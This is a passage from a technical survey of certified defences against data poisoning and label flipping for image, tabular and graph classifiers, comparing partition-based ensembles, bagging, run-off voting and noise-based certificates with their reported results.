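An attacker can choose which partition a poisoned image lands in. With the pixel-sum hash, brightening one pixel by a few levels is often enough. Wang and Feizi dispute that this is easy for partitioning in general. Their alternative hash multiplies each pixel value by a random weight and takes the sum modulo a large prime. This makes it harder to choose the partition, but probably only while the weights are secret. An attacker who knows the hash can try slight variations of an image until one lands in the right partition, which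 takes about *k* attempts. The certificate holds even then, because the proof already covers the case where every change hits a different partition that voted for the winner.

Training must also be reproducible, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seeds. Each base classifier gets a different seed, the number of its partition.

When every partition used the same random seed, the base classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, although they had no training images in common. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, separate seeds raised the ensemble's clean accuracy from 92.9% to 93.4%, while the average accuracy of the base classifiers stayed at 49.5%. The shared mistakes may occur because the seed controls how the training procedure randomly crops the images.

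Preprocessing can break independence in a less obvious way. Image networks usually rescale their inputs by the mean and spread of the training images. The published code that Levine and Feizi started from calculated these constants from the whole training set, even for a network trained on a small part of it, so one inserted image would have slightly changed the input to every base classifier. Levine and Feizi corrected this by calculating the constants separately for each partition.

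### Why MNIST tolerates hundreds of changes and CIFAR-10 only nine

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of 39,209 German road signs in 43 classes. They measured median certified robustness in units of the symmetric difference.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images in each | Base classifier accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
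| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On MNIST, the median of 448 covers 448 insertions (0.75% of the training set) or 224 altered images. On CIFAR-10, the median of 9 covers nine insertions (0.018% of the training set) or four altered images. Both medians apply even if the attacker chooses a different set of poisoned samples for each test image. An attacker who must use one poisoned training set for all test images would probably do less damage.

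The main reason for the contrast is that a network can learn more from a small partition of MNIST than from one of CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on 50 images is right 77% of the time on MNIST's digits but only 23% of the time on CIFAR-10's photographs. MNIST, unlike CIFAR-10, can therefore be split into more than a thousand partitions that each train a classifier with a useful vote.

This also explains why the CIFAR-10 median falls from 9 to 5 when the number of partitions rises from 50 to 250. With 50 partitions, a certificate of 9 requires a lead of at least 18 votes, or 36% of the total. With 250 partitions, a certificate of 5 requires a lead of 10 votes, or 4%. The share of votes affected by each poisoned sample falls to a fifth of what it was, but the median image's percentage lead falls to about a ninth.

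The median certificate can be misleading when accuracy is close to 50%. With 250 partitions, only 55.7% of images are classified correctly, so the median image is among the least secure of those. With 1,000 partitions, fewer than half are classified correctly, so there is no median certificate, even though some images may have large certificates. Levine and Feizi found that more partitions generally produced larger certificates but lower accuracy.

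Lighting was part of the difficulty with the road signs. A small partition may contain a particular sign only in daylight or only in shadow. When Levine and Feizi evened out the brightness of the images before training 50 base classifiers, base accuracy rose from 73.9% to 81.0% and the median certificate rose from 20 to 23.

Voting cannot fully make up for weak base classifiers. Wang and Feizi divided ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, into 16 partitions of about 80,000 images each, or about 80 for each of the 1,000 classes. The base classifiers were right on 10.9% of test images and the vote on 18.3%, compared with 52.5% for a single network trained on all the data.

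### When only the labels can be poisoned

Sometimes an attacker can change labels but not the samples themselves, for example by marking genuine emails as spam. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the first certificates for individual predictions under any kind of poisoning, and applied them to this case. On a dataset of dogs and fish with 1,800 training images, they could change an ordinary classifier's answer on more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels, chosen separately for each test image.

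Rosenfeld and colleagues' defence applies random replacement to the training labels. In principle, it flips each label with a fixed probability *q*, trains a classifier, repeats this many times and takes a vote. To avoid training many classifiers, they use linear regression on fixed image features. The score of a test image is then a weighted sum of the training labels, so the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the probability that random flips push the score across the boundary between two classes. Computing this bound needs no sampling, so the certificate is deterministic.

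For two classes, if the winner has a share *p* of this imaginary vote, their simplest formula certifies *r* label flips when

*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / [2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))].

With *q* = 12%, a winning share of 99% certifies only one flip. To certify 100 flips, the losing class must have a share below about 10⁻¹³². Confirming a share that small by training classifiers would take an unrealistic number of them, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used the Chernoff bound, which they calculated with high-precision arithmetic. A tighter formula certifies about twice as many flips for the same share. On the dog and fish images, their classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of the test set against 23 flips.

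Levine and Feizi created a version of Deep Partition Aggregation that defends against flipped labels and works with deep networks. If the images are trustworthy, only the labels have to be partitioned, and every base classifier can use all the images without their labels. A network first learns general image features from the whole unlabelled training set, for instance by learning to recognise how far an image has been rotated. This step happens only once, and each base classifier then learns only how these features relate to the classes, using the labels in its own partition.

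The base classifiers can share these features because flipping a label does not change them. If the attacker could also insert or alter images, one poisoned image could affect the features and, through them, every vote, so the certificate would no longer hold.

Partitions can also be more even when the attacker can change only labels. Hashing produces partitions of varying size, and a base classifier loses more accuracy from having unusually few samples than it gains from having unusually many. The label-flip version instead sorts the images and assigns them to partitions in turn, which is safe because the attacker cannot change their order. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, this raised the median certificate from 606 label flips to 645. It made little difference on the other two datasets.

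The certificate is again half the vote gap, rounded down, but it is now measured in label flips, each of which affects only one partition. A flip also affects only one partition in the ordinary version with the pixel-sum hash, because that hash ignores labels. The ordinary version's median certificate of 448 on MNIST therefore also covers 448 label flips, even though each flip counts as two changes in the symmetric difference.

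| Dataset | Partitions | Base classifier accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| Road signs | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, the shared features raise the accuracy of a base classifier trained on 50 labelled images from 23.2% to 75.8%. The defender can then use 1,000 partitions, which gives a median certificate of 392 label flips and 89.0% clean accuracy. With 50 or 250 partitions, the base classifiers agree so often that the median certificate is at or just below half the number of partitions, the maximum possible with voting. The improvement on MNIST is much smaller because 50 images are already enough to learn digits fairly well without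 the shared features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues had certified a median of 175 label flips on CIFAR-10. Both defences used SimCLR features, so most of the increase to 392 probably comes from partitioning. The difference is even larger on MNIST, where Rosenfeld and colleagues' defence had a clean accuracy below 60% and could not certify most images as correct against 200 flips. But it used 30 features from a simple statistical method, while Levine and Feizi used a deep network, so the MNIST comparison is weaker evidence about the certificates.

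Levine and Feizi also tried an extreme case, telling handwritten 1s from 7s with 13,007 partitions of one label each. They first sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters. Each base classifier then gives its one label to every image in the same cluster as its labelled image, and the opposite label to every image in the other cluster. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and every prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. The certificate is so large because the clustering separates nearly all the 1s from the 7s without labels, which are needed only to decide which cluster is the 1s. Few tasks have classes that are this easy to separate without labels.

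### Disjoint partitions or random subsets?

A defender could also draw each base classifier's training data at random, as randomized ablation does with pixels. In the earlier example with 1,200 partitions and 200 flipped labels, the affected share of base classifiers was at most 0.167 for disjoint partitions and 0.154 for random subsets.

This is a small disadvantage to accept for an exact certificate, but it grows with the size of the attack. At 485 flips, the median in the MNIST table, the shares are 0.404 for partitioning and 0.334 for random subsets, so partitioning requires a lead of 81% of the vote, while random subsets would require 67%.

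*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derived certificates for random subsets at about the same time. Bagging is a standard ensemble method that trains each model on a subset drawn at random with replacement, so a sample can appear in it more than once. If *r* of the *n* training samples are altered, a subset of *s* draws contains none of them with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)^*s*. By the usual gap test, the prediction is safe if the lead in vote shares is greater than 2[1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*s*].

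If the attacker can only remove samples, the factor of two disappears. Removing a sample eliminates the subsets that contained it without replacing them, so the attacker can take votes from the winner but cannot give them to another class. With partitions, the factor remains because a partition that loses a sample still has a vote, which could go to the runner-up.

The table shows both certificates for an MNIST image where the winning class has 75% of the vote and the runner-up has 15%. Each base classifier is trained on 50 images. The last column uses the confidence level that Jia and colleagues chose.

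| Attack | 1,200 partitions | Random subsets, exact vote shares | Random subsets, shares estimated from 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted images | 360 | 566 | about 440 |
| Removed images | 360 | 1,089 | about 700 |
| Altered images | 180 | 426 | about 300 |

For the same votes, random subsets therefore give larger certificates, even after allowing for sampling error. The difference is greatest for removed and altered images. However, the guarantee is probabilistic. Jia and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set is wrong, and the classifier abstains when the top two classes' estimated vote shares are too close to separate clearly.

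Sampling also gives a weaker guarantee when the defender cannot train many base classifiers. Since the same models label all 10,000 test images, each estimate has to be extremely reliable. At that confidence level, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models proves that the winner's true share is at least 98.2%, but a unanimous vote of 50 proves only 69%. On CIFAR-10, training 50 base classifiers on 1,000 images each took Levine and Feizi about 75 minutes on one graphics card. Training 1,000 would take about 25 hours.

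With subsets of 100 images, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 inserted, removed or altered training images. Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they count an altered image as two changes, while Jia and colleagues count it as one. Levine and Feizi's medians therefore have to be halved for a fair comparison on altered images.

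Bagging does not require deterministic training, because the probability that a model votes for a class can include the randomness of both the draw and the training. Jia and colleagues also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably by using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, assuming that network had not been poisoned. Partitioning could use such features too, since an attacker who controls only the CIFAR-10 training set cannot change them.

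Random subsets are much weaker if they are fixed and the attacker knows their contents. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compared 50 fixed random subsets of CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions made by hashing, with about 1,000 images in each. Against an attack budget equal to 5% of the number of models, the random subsets certified 2,621 of the 10,000 test images as correct, and the partitions certified 6,305. At 10%, or five changes, the random subsets certified none and the partitions certified 5,864. An image appears in one random subset on average, but by chance about 20 of the 50,000 images appear in six or more. Five well-chosen images can therefore affect more than half of the models, whereas with partitions each image can affect only one model.

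## How have later poisoning defences extended partitioning?

Deep Partition Aggregation's certificate assumes that every poisoned sample moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, and it does not use the base classifiers that vote for other classes. Finite Aggregation and run-off election get larger certificates by using more of this information. Later methods also partition other things, such as table columns or graph links.

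### Reusing each sample in several models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the training set into smaller partitions and uses each one several times. A hash function divides the samples among *k* × *d* partitions, where *k* and *d* are settings of the method. Each of the *k* × *d* base classifiers trains on *d* partitions, and each partition goes to *d* classifiers.

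With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, each of the 1,600 base classifiers trains on about a fiftieth of the data. An inserted image can affect 32 of the 1,600 votes, also a fiftieth. Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 partitions has the same two shares. The gain comes from checking how the 32 affected classifiers actually vote.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case. Suppose six base classifiers, trained on disjoint partitions, cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned sample can change a "cat" vote to "dog", which leaves the two classes tied at two votes each. Finite Aggregation might instead use twelve base classifiers with the same proportions of votes, six for "cat" and two for each of the others. Suppose they are arranged in a ring, each small partition helps train two neighbouring classifiers, and no two neighbours both vote "cat". A poisoned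 sample can then affect only one "cat" vote. At worst, it changes that vote and a neighbour's to "dog", which leaves "cat" ahead by 5 to 4.

If two neighbours had both voted "cat", one sample could have produced a 4 to 4 tie, and the extra models would have brought no benefit. The certificate therefore depends on which classifiers cast which votes. For each rival class, Wang and colleagues calculate how far each small partition could reduce the winner's lead. Each base classifier trained on that partition adds 2 to the total if it votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third class, and 0 if it already votes for the rival. The prediction is safe against *r* inserted or removed samples if, for every rival, the *r* largest totals add up to no more than the winner's lead. If the rival would win a tie, the lead must be one vote larger.

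Each number is at most 2*d*, so this certificate is never smaller than the one from plain counting on the same votes. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, it was larger for 38% of test images, usually by one change. On MNIST with *k* = 1,200 and the same *d*, it was larger for 58% of images, by an average of 18 changes.

Certified accuracy was up to 3.1 percentage points higher than with Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the German road signs. Clean accuracy hardly changed, because each base classifier still trains on the same amount of data. But training takes *d* times as long, and small values of *d* improve certified accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, certified accuracy against ten changes was 46.4% for Deep Partition Aggregation, 46.6% with *d* = 5 and 50.3% with *d* = 32.

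The gain also nearly disappears for the largest attacks. Against 20 changes in the same setting, certified accuracy rose only from 19.4% to 19.9%. Under plain counting, a prediction is certified against 20 changes only if the winner leads by 80% of the votes. With a lead that large, an attacker can probably find 20 small partitions whose base classifiers all vote for the winner, so the new calculation gives the same answer as the old one.

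As *d* grows, the scheme approaches one in which every sample appears in each subset independently with probability 1/*k*, which is close to the random subsets of Jia and colleagues. For the same votes, random subsets give larger certificates than partitions, but Wang and colleagues report that partitions have done better in practice. On CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation can certify more than 46% of test images against ten inserted images and about 34% against 20. The published figures for random subsets are below 40% and below 25%, but the comparison is not quite fair because the random-subset methods also allow for a somewhat more general attacker.

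### A run-off between the top two classes

Each base classifier scores every class and votes for the one it scores highest. If that class finishes third or lower, the vote does not affect the winner's lead over the runner-up. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) makes use of the classifiers that cast such votes by adding a second round, in which every base classifier votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. The models stay the same, so the method needs no extra training.

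Suppose eleven base classifiers choose between three classes. Five vote for "cat", four for "dog" and two for "deer", and the six others all give "cat" their second-highest score. In an ordinary vote, "cat" leads by one, so the certificate covers zero changes. In the run-off, both "deer" voters switch to "cat", which beats "dog" 7 to 4. The table shows every way one change could hurt "cat".

| Change | First round: cat, dog, deer | Ordinary vote | Run-off |
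|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 2 | Cat wins | Cat 7, dog 4 |
| A cat vote becomes dog | 4, 5, 2 | Dog wins | Cat 6, dog 5 |
| A cat vote becomes deer | 4, 4, 3 | Tie | Cat 6, dog 5 |
| A dog vote becomes deer | 5, 3, 3 | Cat wins | Cat 7, dog 4, or cat 8, deer 3 |
| A deer vote becomes dog | 5, 5, 1 | Tie | Cat 6, dog 5 |

"Cat" wins the run-off in every row, so the prediction is certified against one change. Two changes can be enough to change the prediction. If two "cat" votes become "deer", "cat" has 3 votes and the other two classes have 4 each, so "cat" does not reach the second round.

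The certificate is harder to calculate than for an ordinary vote because the attacker has several options. The simplest is to make the runner-up win the second round, which requires changing about half as many votes as the winner's lead in that round. The attacker can also replace the runner-up with a third class that does better against the winner, possibly by taking votes away from the runner-up. The third class must overtake the runner-up in the first round and the winner in the second. Because one changed vote can help with both, the bound is the larger of the two requirements, not their sum.

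The attacker can also eliminate the winner in the first round by getting two classes ahead of it. Turning a vote for the winner into a vote for one of these classes reduces the winner's lead over that class by two and its lead over the other by one. If the winner leads both by ten votes, the two leads add up to 20 and each change removes at most three, so the attacker needs at least seven changes to catch up with both. Catching up with one would take only five. Rezaei and colleagues find the exact minimum by filling in a table from the smallest leads upwards. The final certificate comes from whichever of the attacker's options requires the fewest changes.

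Adding the run-off to Deep Partition Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on road signs. Unlike Finite Aggregation, the run-off helps most against large attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, it certified more images than Finite Aggregation with *d* = 32 against 15 or more changes, even though the latter takes 32 times as much training. The run-off slightly lowers clean accuracy, because the second round also counts models that misclassified the image in the first. For very small attacks, this loss can outweigh the benefit.

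The run-off also works with Finite Aggregation and with a simpler way of using extra computing time, which an anonymous reviewer suggested to Rezaei and colleagues. This boosted version trains several networks with different random seeds on each partition and averages their scores to decide a single vote. A poisoned sample still affects only one vote, and the averaging makes each vote more reliable.

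The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50.

| Defence | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Boosted partitions with run-off | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
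| Boosted partitions with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

Against 20 changes, certified accuracy in the last row is almost 28 points higher than Finite Aggregation's. The run-off accounts for little of this, since it added at most 3.7 points to the boosted ensemble on CIFAR-10. Surprisingly, going from 16 to 32 networks per partition between the last two rows raised certified accuracy against 20 changes by 20 points. The same step made almost no difference on road signs, and going from 8 to 16 networks did not help on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions. Some other change in the training, such as more varied versions of the images, may explain most of the 20-point gain.

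### Splitting the columns instead of the rows

Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training samples among its base classifiers. Hammoudeh and Lowd's Feature Partition Aggregation instead divides the features, which for images are the pixels. Each base classifier uses only its own features, both in training and in prediction.

Feature Partition Aggregation suits data that come from many sources. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a network of sensors, each of which supplies one column. An attacker who takes over one sensor can falsify that column in every training row and every test input. All the partitions of Deep Partition Aggregation would then contain false data, so it could certify nothing. Randomized ablation would not help either, because it assumes clean training data. With Feature Partition Aggregation, the attacker would affect only one vote.

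The certificate counts the features that the attacker alters in the training set, the test input or both. If the attacker alters features 3 and 7 in training and features 7 and 12 in the test input, the count is three, because feature 7 counts once. By the usual argument, the prediction is safe if this count is at most half of the vote gap, after allowing for ties. A certificate of 25 pixels on CIFAR-10 therefore covers changes to those pixels in all 50,000 training images, or up to 1.25 million pixels in total. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.0% of test images at that level with 180 base classifiers.

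The table compares the settings with the highest median certificates against the improved version of randomized ablation. The image medians use the run-off, which raised them from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

| Dataset | Features | Base classifiers | Median certificate, partitioned features | Median certificate, randomized ablation | Accuracy, partitioned features | Accuracy, randomized ablation |
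|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 | 13 | 10 | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 60 | 12 | 10 | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 3 | 1 | 65.5% | 67.2% |

Weather and Ames are tabular datasets for predicting temperatures and house prices. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true price. The ensemble returns the median of its members' predictions, which stays below the upper limit as long as more than half of those predictions do. Checking each limit is therefore like certifying a vote between two classes.

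With fewer base classifiers, Feature Partition Aggregation can match randomized ablation's median certified robustness at a higher accuracy. At a median of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 75.0%, about ten points higher than randomized ablation's. On the two tabular datasets, part of the advantage comes from the type of model. Hammoudeh and Lowd used decision trees for Feature Partition Aggregation, which usually work well on tabular data. Decision trees cannot easily handle the missing values that randomized ablation creates, so they used linear models for that method. Feature Partition Aggregation still performed better when both methods used linear models.

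With 115 base classifiers on CIFAR-10, each uses only about nine pixels of an image. The best simple rule for choosing these pixels is to space them evenly across the image, so that each classifier gets some of the informative centre and few near-duplicates. Compared with random partitions, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. Each classifier also uses the same pixel positions every time, which is probably easier to learn from than the constantly changing positions in randomized ablation.

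The spacing also makes the guarantee independent of a patch's shape. The defence certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 24 pixels. Column smoothing certified more images against 5 × 5 squares, 57.7%, but its certified accuracy against 24-pixel patches ranged from zero to 72.7%, depending on their shape.

The main guarantee assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels. Every base classifier uses all the labels, so one false label could affect every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd cover attacks on labels in a separate theoretical analysis. Inserting a row could also affect every vote, because a new row adds a value to every column. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who can insert whole images into the training set, the kind of attacker Deep Partition Aggregation was designed for.

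### Partitioning a graph

Cora-ML is a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. An attacker could give some papers false labels, or add and delete links. Gosch and colleagues partition the labels, the links or both. They keep the papers' own features, which they assume are clean, in every partition.

Their general certificate multiplies the number of changed objects by the number of partitions each one can reach. Their own scheme assigns each label and link to exactly one partition, so flipping a label, adding a link or deleting a link affects one vote. Redirecting a link affects up to two, as altering an image does.

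When an object has to appear in several partitions, poisoning it can change several votes. Suppose a defender who partitions both labels and links wants 500 partitions of the links but has only enough labels for 50. Each set of labels would then have to be used for ten base classifiers, so one flipped label could change ten votes. Gosch and colleagues avoid this by using equal numbers of label and link partitions.

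Plain partitioning leaves too few labels or links in each part to train a useful model, so each base classifier first generates more. In a citation graph, labels spread along links from each labelled paper to its neighbours, then more weakly to their neighbours, until every paper's class scores settle. The 50 papers with the highest scores for each class then receive that class as a provisional label. A graph network trains on this enlarged set and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. Spreading labels before training the network usually works best because, with 80 partitions of Cora-ML, each has only about ten real labels, too few to train a good network.

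To add links, the procedure trains a first network on the few that remain, then connects pairs of papers that this network confidently assigns to the same class. This can add many times the number of links in the original graph. The procedure then trains a second network on the denser graph and uses its prediction as the vote.

These additions do not weaken the certificate. Each base classifier generates them from its own partition and the clean features, so a false label or link in one partition cannot affect the additions in another. Gosch and colleagues tried three types of graph network, and clean accuracy rose to about 80% with partitioned labels, 76% with partitioned links and 67% with both.

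A network that ignores links is immune to changed links, so a certificate against such changes is useful only if it guarantees higher accuracy than that network. On Cora-ML, the network without links classifies 74.0% of papers correctly. A GCN, a common type of graph network, reaches 78.8% when it trains on the whole graph without any protection, so a certificate for a GCN ensemble is useful only in a narrow range of accuracy. The range is wider for APPNP, a stronger type of network, which reaches 85.1%. Gosch and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of PGNNCert, an earlier partitioning method, stayed below the accuracy of the network without links on every dataset they tested. Their own method exceeded that accuracy, using 800 partitions in the main experiments.

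Protecting against false labels and false links together is harder. On the smaller graphs, only about ten partitions were practical, and almost no predictions were certified against even one change. PubMed, with 19,717 papers, allowed 200 partitions and gave much better results. The method also depends on most links joining papers of the same class. In artificial graphs, it began to help when 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a related citation network, 81% of links join papers of the same class.

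### Limiting how much each sample can change

Partitioning defences must allow for one altered sample changing a vote completely, even if the alteration is faint. If the attacker can make only small alterations, adding random noise can hide them, as in randomized smoothing. Rose and Oprea combine noise with random subsets of the training data. They draw a subset, add noise to its images and, if necessary, its labels, train a base classifier on it and apply that classifier to a noisy copy of the test image. Repeating this thousands of times gives an estimate of each class's share of the vote.

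The certificate depends on how much an attack can change the distribution of the noisy training sets. An *f*-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The simplest of the many *f*-divergences is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If the attack can shift the distribution of noisy training sets by a total variation of at most *τ*, no class's share of the vote can change by more than *τ*. The prediction is then safe if the gap between the top two classes' vote shares is greater than 2*τ*.

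This is the gap test again, with *τ* in place of *D*, the share of affected views. The difference is that an affected subset no longer has to count in full. Suppose the attacker may move each poisoned image by an L2 distance of up to *ε*, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel. If *P*(*s*) is the probability that a subset contains *s* poisoned images, then

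*τ* = Σ *P*(*s*) × [2Φ(*ε*√*s* / 2*σ*) − 1],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term in square brackets is 0 for a subset without poison and approaches 1 as *ε* grows. With no limit on *ε*, the sum is simply the probability that a subset contains any poison, which is the certificate for random subsets of Jia and colleagues.

For example, the formula gives the following requirements when each subset has 100 images, 0.5% of the training images are poisoned, and the noise has *σ* = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

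| Largest change to each poisoned image | *τ* | Vote gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance of 1 | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| L2 distance of 2 | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| No limit | 39.4% | 78.8% |

The limit gives almost no benefit at a distance of 2, and Rose and Oprea's experiments show the same pattern. On MNIST, certificates were much larger for a distance of 1 than for unlimited changes, but hardly larger for a distance of 2. More noise would hide larger changes, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which reduces the vote gap. Rose and Oprea conclude that random subsets without noise are better against large changes.

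Total variation is easy to interpret but often gives a weak bound, especially in a backdoor attack, where the attacker also alters the test image and so affects every vote. With the same noise, moving the test image by a distance of 1 produces a total variation of 68%, so certification would require a vote gap of 137%, which is impossible. Yet Cohen and colleagues' exact bound for Gaussian noise certifies the prediction against that change if the winner has more than 97.7% of the vote. Rose and Oprea therefore rely mainly on a more detailed family of measures called hockey-stick divergences. Their procedure searches for the worst vote shares that these measures allow after an attack, and certifies the prediction if the winner still leads.

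This approach is flexible because the bounds for the random subsets, the image noise and the label noise can be worked out separately and then combined, so a new threat model does not need a new proof. The approach also exactly reproduces the certificates of several earlier defences, including those of Jia and colleagues for altered images.

Its main experimental comparison is with RAB, an earlier backdoor defence that adds noise to the whole training set without drawing subsets. Every model in RAB trains on all the poisoned images, so the noise has to grow with the square root of their number. A small subset usually contains only a few of them, so it needs much less noise. Rose and Oprea tested both methods on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, allowing the attacker to change each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of up to 1. RAB could certify almost nothing once more than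 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, while the new method had a certified accuracy of over 45% when 2% were poisoned. This is much better than RAB but still weak, since a classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time and immune to every attack.

Adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. When the task was to tell 1s from 7s, heavy noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, random subsets without noise did better, probably because the model can learn the classes only from the labels, and noise quickly destroys that information.

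This framework protects against small changes to every feature of a limited number of training samples, combined with small changes to the test input, and can also cover false labels, whereas Feature Partition Aggregation protects against unlimited changes to a few features in every sample. Neither covers inserted samples. Rose and Oprea's certificates are probabilistic and hold with 99.9% confidence. They trained 10,000 base classifiers for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, while Hammoudeh and Lowd needed 60 and 115, respectively.

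## Where are the certified bounds loose?

A certificate guarantees a minimum attack size, but the smallest attack that works may be much larger. One possible reason is that the proof derives a weaker bound than the vote shares allow. A proof based on vote shares also ignores which view produced which vote, and it assumes that a single change is enough to control a base classifier.

### Can the same vote shares prove more?

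Jia and colleagues proved that the gap test gives the largest possible certificate for randomized ablation if we know only the vote shares. They did this by constructing a base classifier that has the observed vote shares and fails, or at least ties, once the attacker changes one pixel more than the certificate covers.

Suppose each view of an MNIST image shows 45 pixels, and the correct digit gets 85% of the vote, the runner-up 10% and the other digits 5% combined. An attacker who changes seven pixels affects 34.0% of the views, so a certificate requires the correct digit to lead the runner-up by more than 68.0 percentage points. With eight pixels, the attacker affects 37.8% of the views, and the required lead is 75.6 points. The actual lead is 75 points, so the certificate covers changes to seven pixels.

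Now choose any eight pixels and imagine a base classifier that behaves like this:

| What the view contains | Share of views | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the eight pixels, with original values | 37.8% of the original image's views | All for the right digit |
| At least one of the eight pixels, with changed values | 37.8% of the attacked image's views | All for the runner-up |
| None of the eight pixels | 62.2% of either image's views | 47.2% right digit, 10% runner-up, 5% others |

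On the original image, the right digit gets 37.8% + 47.2% = 85% of the vote, and the other shares also match. On the attacked image it keeps only 47.2%, while the runner-up has 10% + 37.8% = 47.8% and wins. This base classifier is consistent with the three shares, so no valid method can certify eight pixels from those shares alone. If the winner's share is smaller than the affected share, all of the winner's votes can come from affected views, and the attack removes them all.

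The imagined classifier gives the right answer whenever it receives one of eight particular pixels, and switches to one particular wrong answer when any of them changes, whatever the other 44 visible pixels contain. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way. The theorem therefore does not rule out substantially larger certificates, but they have to use more information than the vote shares.

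Jia and colleagues also considered classifiers that return several labels, as many online image services do, and certified that the right label stays among the top *k*. This is easier than certifying first place, because the attacker has to lift *k* rivals above the right label and divide the affected views among them. Suppose the right label has 60% of the vote, its closest rivals have 15%, 10% and 5%, and the attacker can affect 30% of the views. The right label might fall to 30% and the first rival could rise to 45%, so first place is not guaranteed. But the attacker can't lift all three rivals above 20%, so the right label stays in the top three. On ImageNet, with five changed pixels, certified accuracy was 69.2% for the top three labels and 60.8% for the top one. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 78.0% and 63.6%.

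For *k* above 1, the certificate is "almost" tight, meaning the true limit might be one pixel higher. The worst attack gives several rival labels exactly equal shares of the vote, but each view can vote for only one label, so a rival may fall short of its equal share by a fraction of a view. The proof covers this shortfall by allowing the attacker one extra pixel, which affects at least one more view. The problem does not arise for top-1 predictions, because the attacker only has to raise one rival's share.

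Even a tight formula gives a smaller certificate if sampling error weakens the estimates it uses. Jia and colleagues compared two ways to bound the runner-up's share of the votes on CIFAR-10. When they gave the runner-up every vote not guaranteed to the winner, as the majority test does, certified accuracy against changes to five pixels was 61.0%. Bounding each class's share separately raised certified accuracy to 63.6%.

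### Does it help to know which view cast which vote?

A defender can tighten a certified bound when an attack can reach only certain combinations of views. In column smoothing, a patch *m* pixels wide affects *m* + *s* − 1 neighbouring bands of width *s*. The original count rule uses only this number and assumes that every affected band voted for the winner. But the classifier has already run on every band, so the defender can check the actual votes for each patch position separately.

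To do this, slide a window of *m* + *s* − 1 neighbouring bands across the image, continuing at the opposite edge. For each window and each rival class, add up how much of the winner's lead a patch there could remove:

- A band that voted only for the winner costs 2 votes of the lead, because it can switch to the rival.
- A band that voted only for a third class, or abstained, costs 1.
- A band that voted only for the rival costs nothing.

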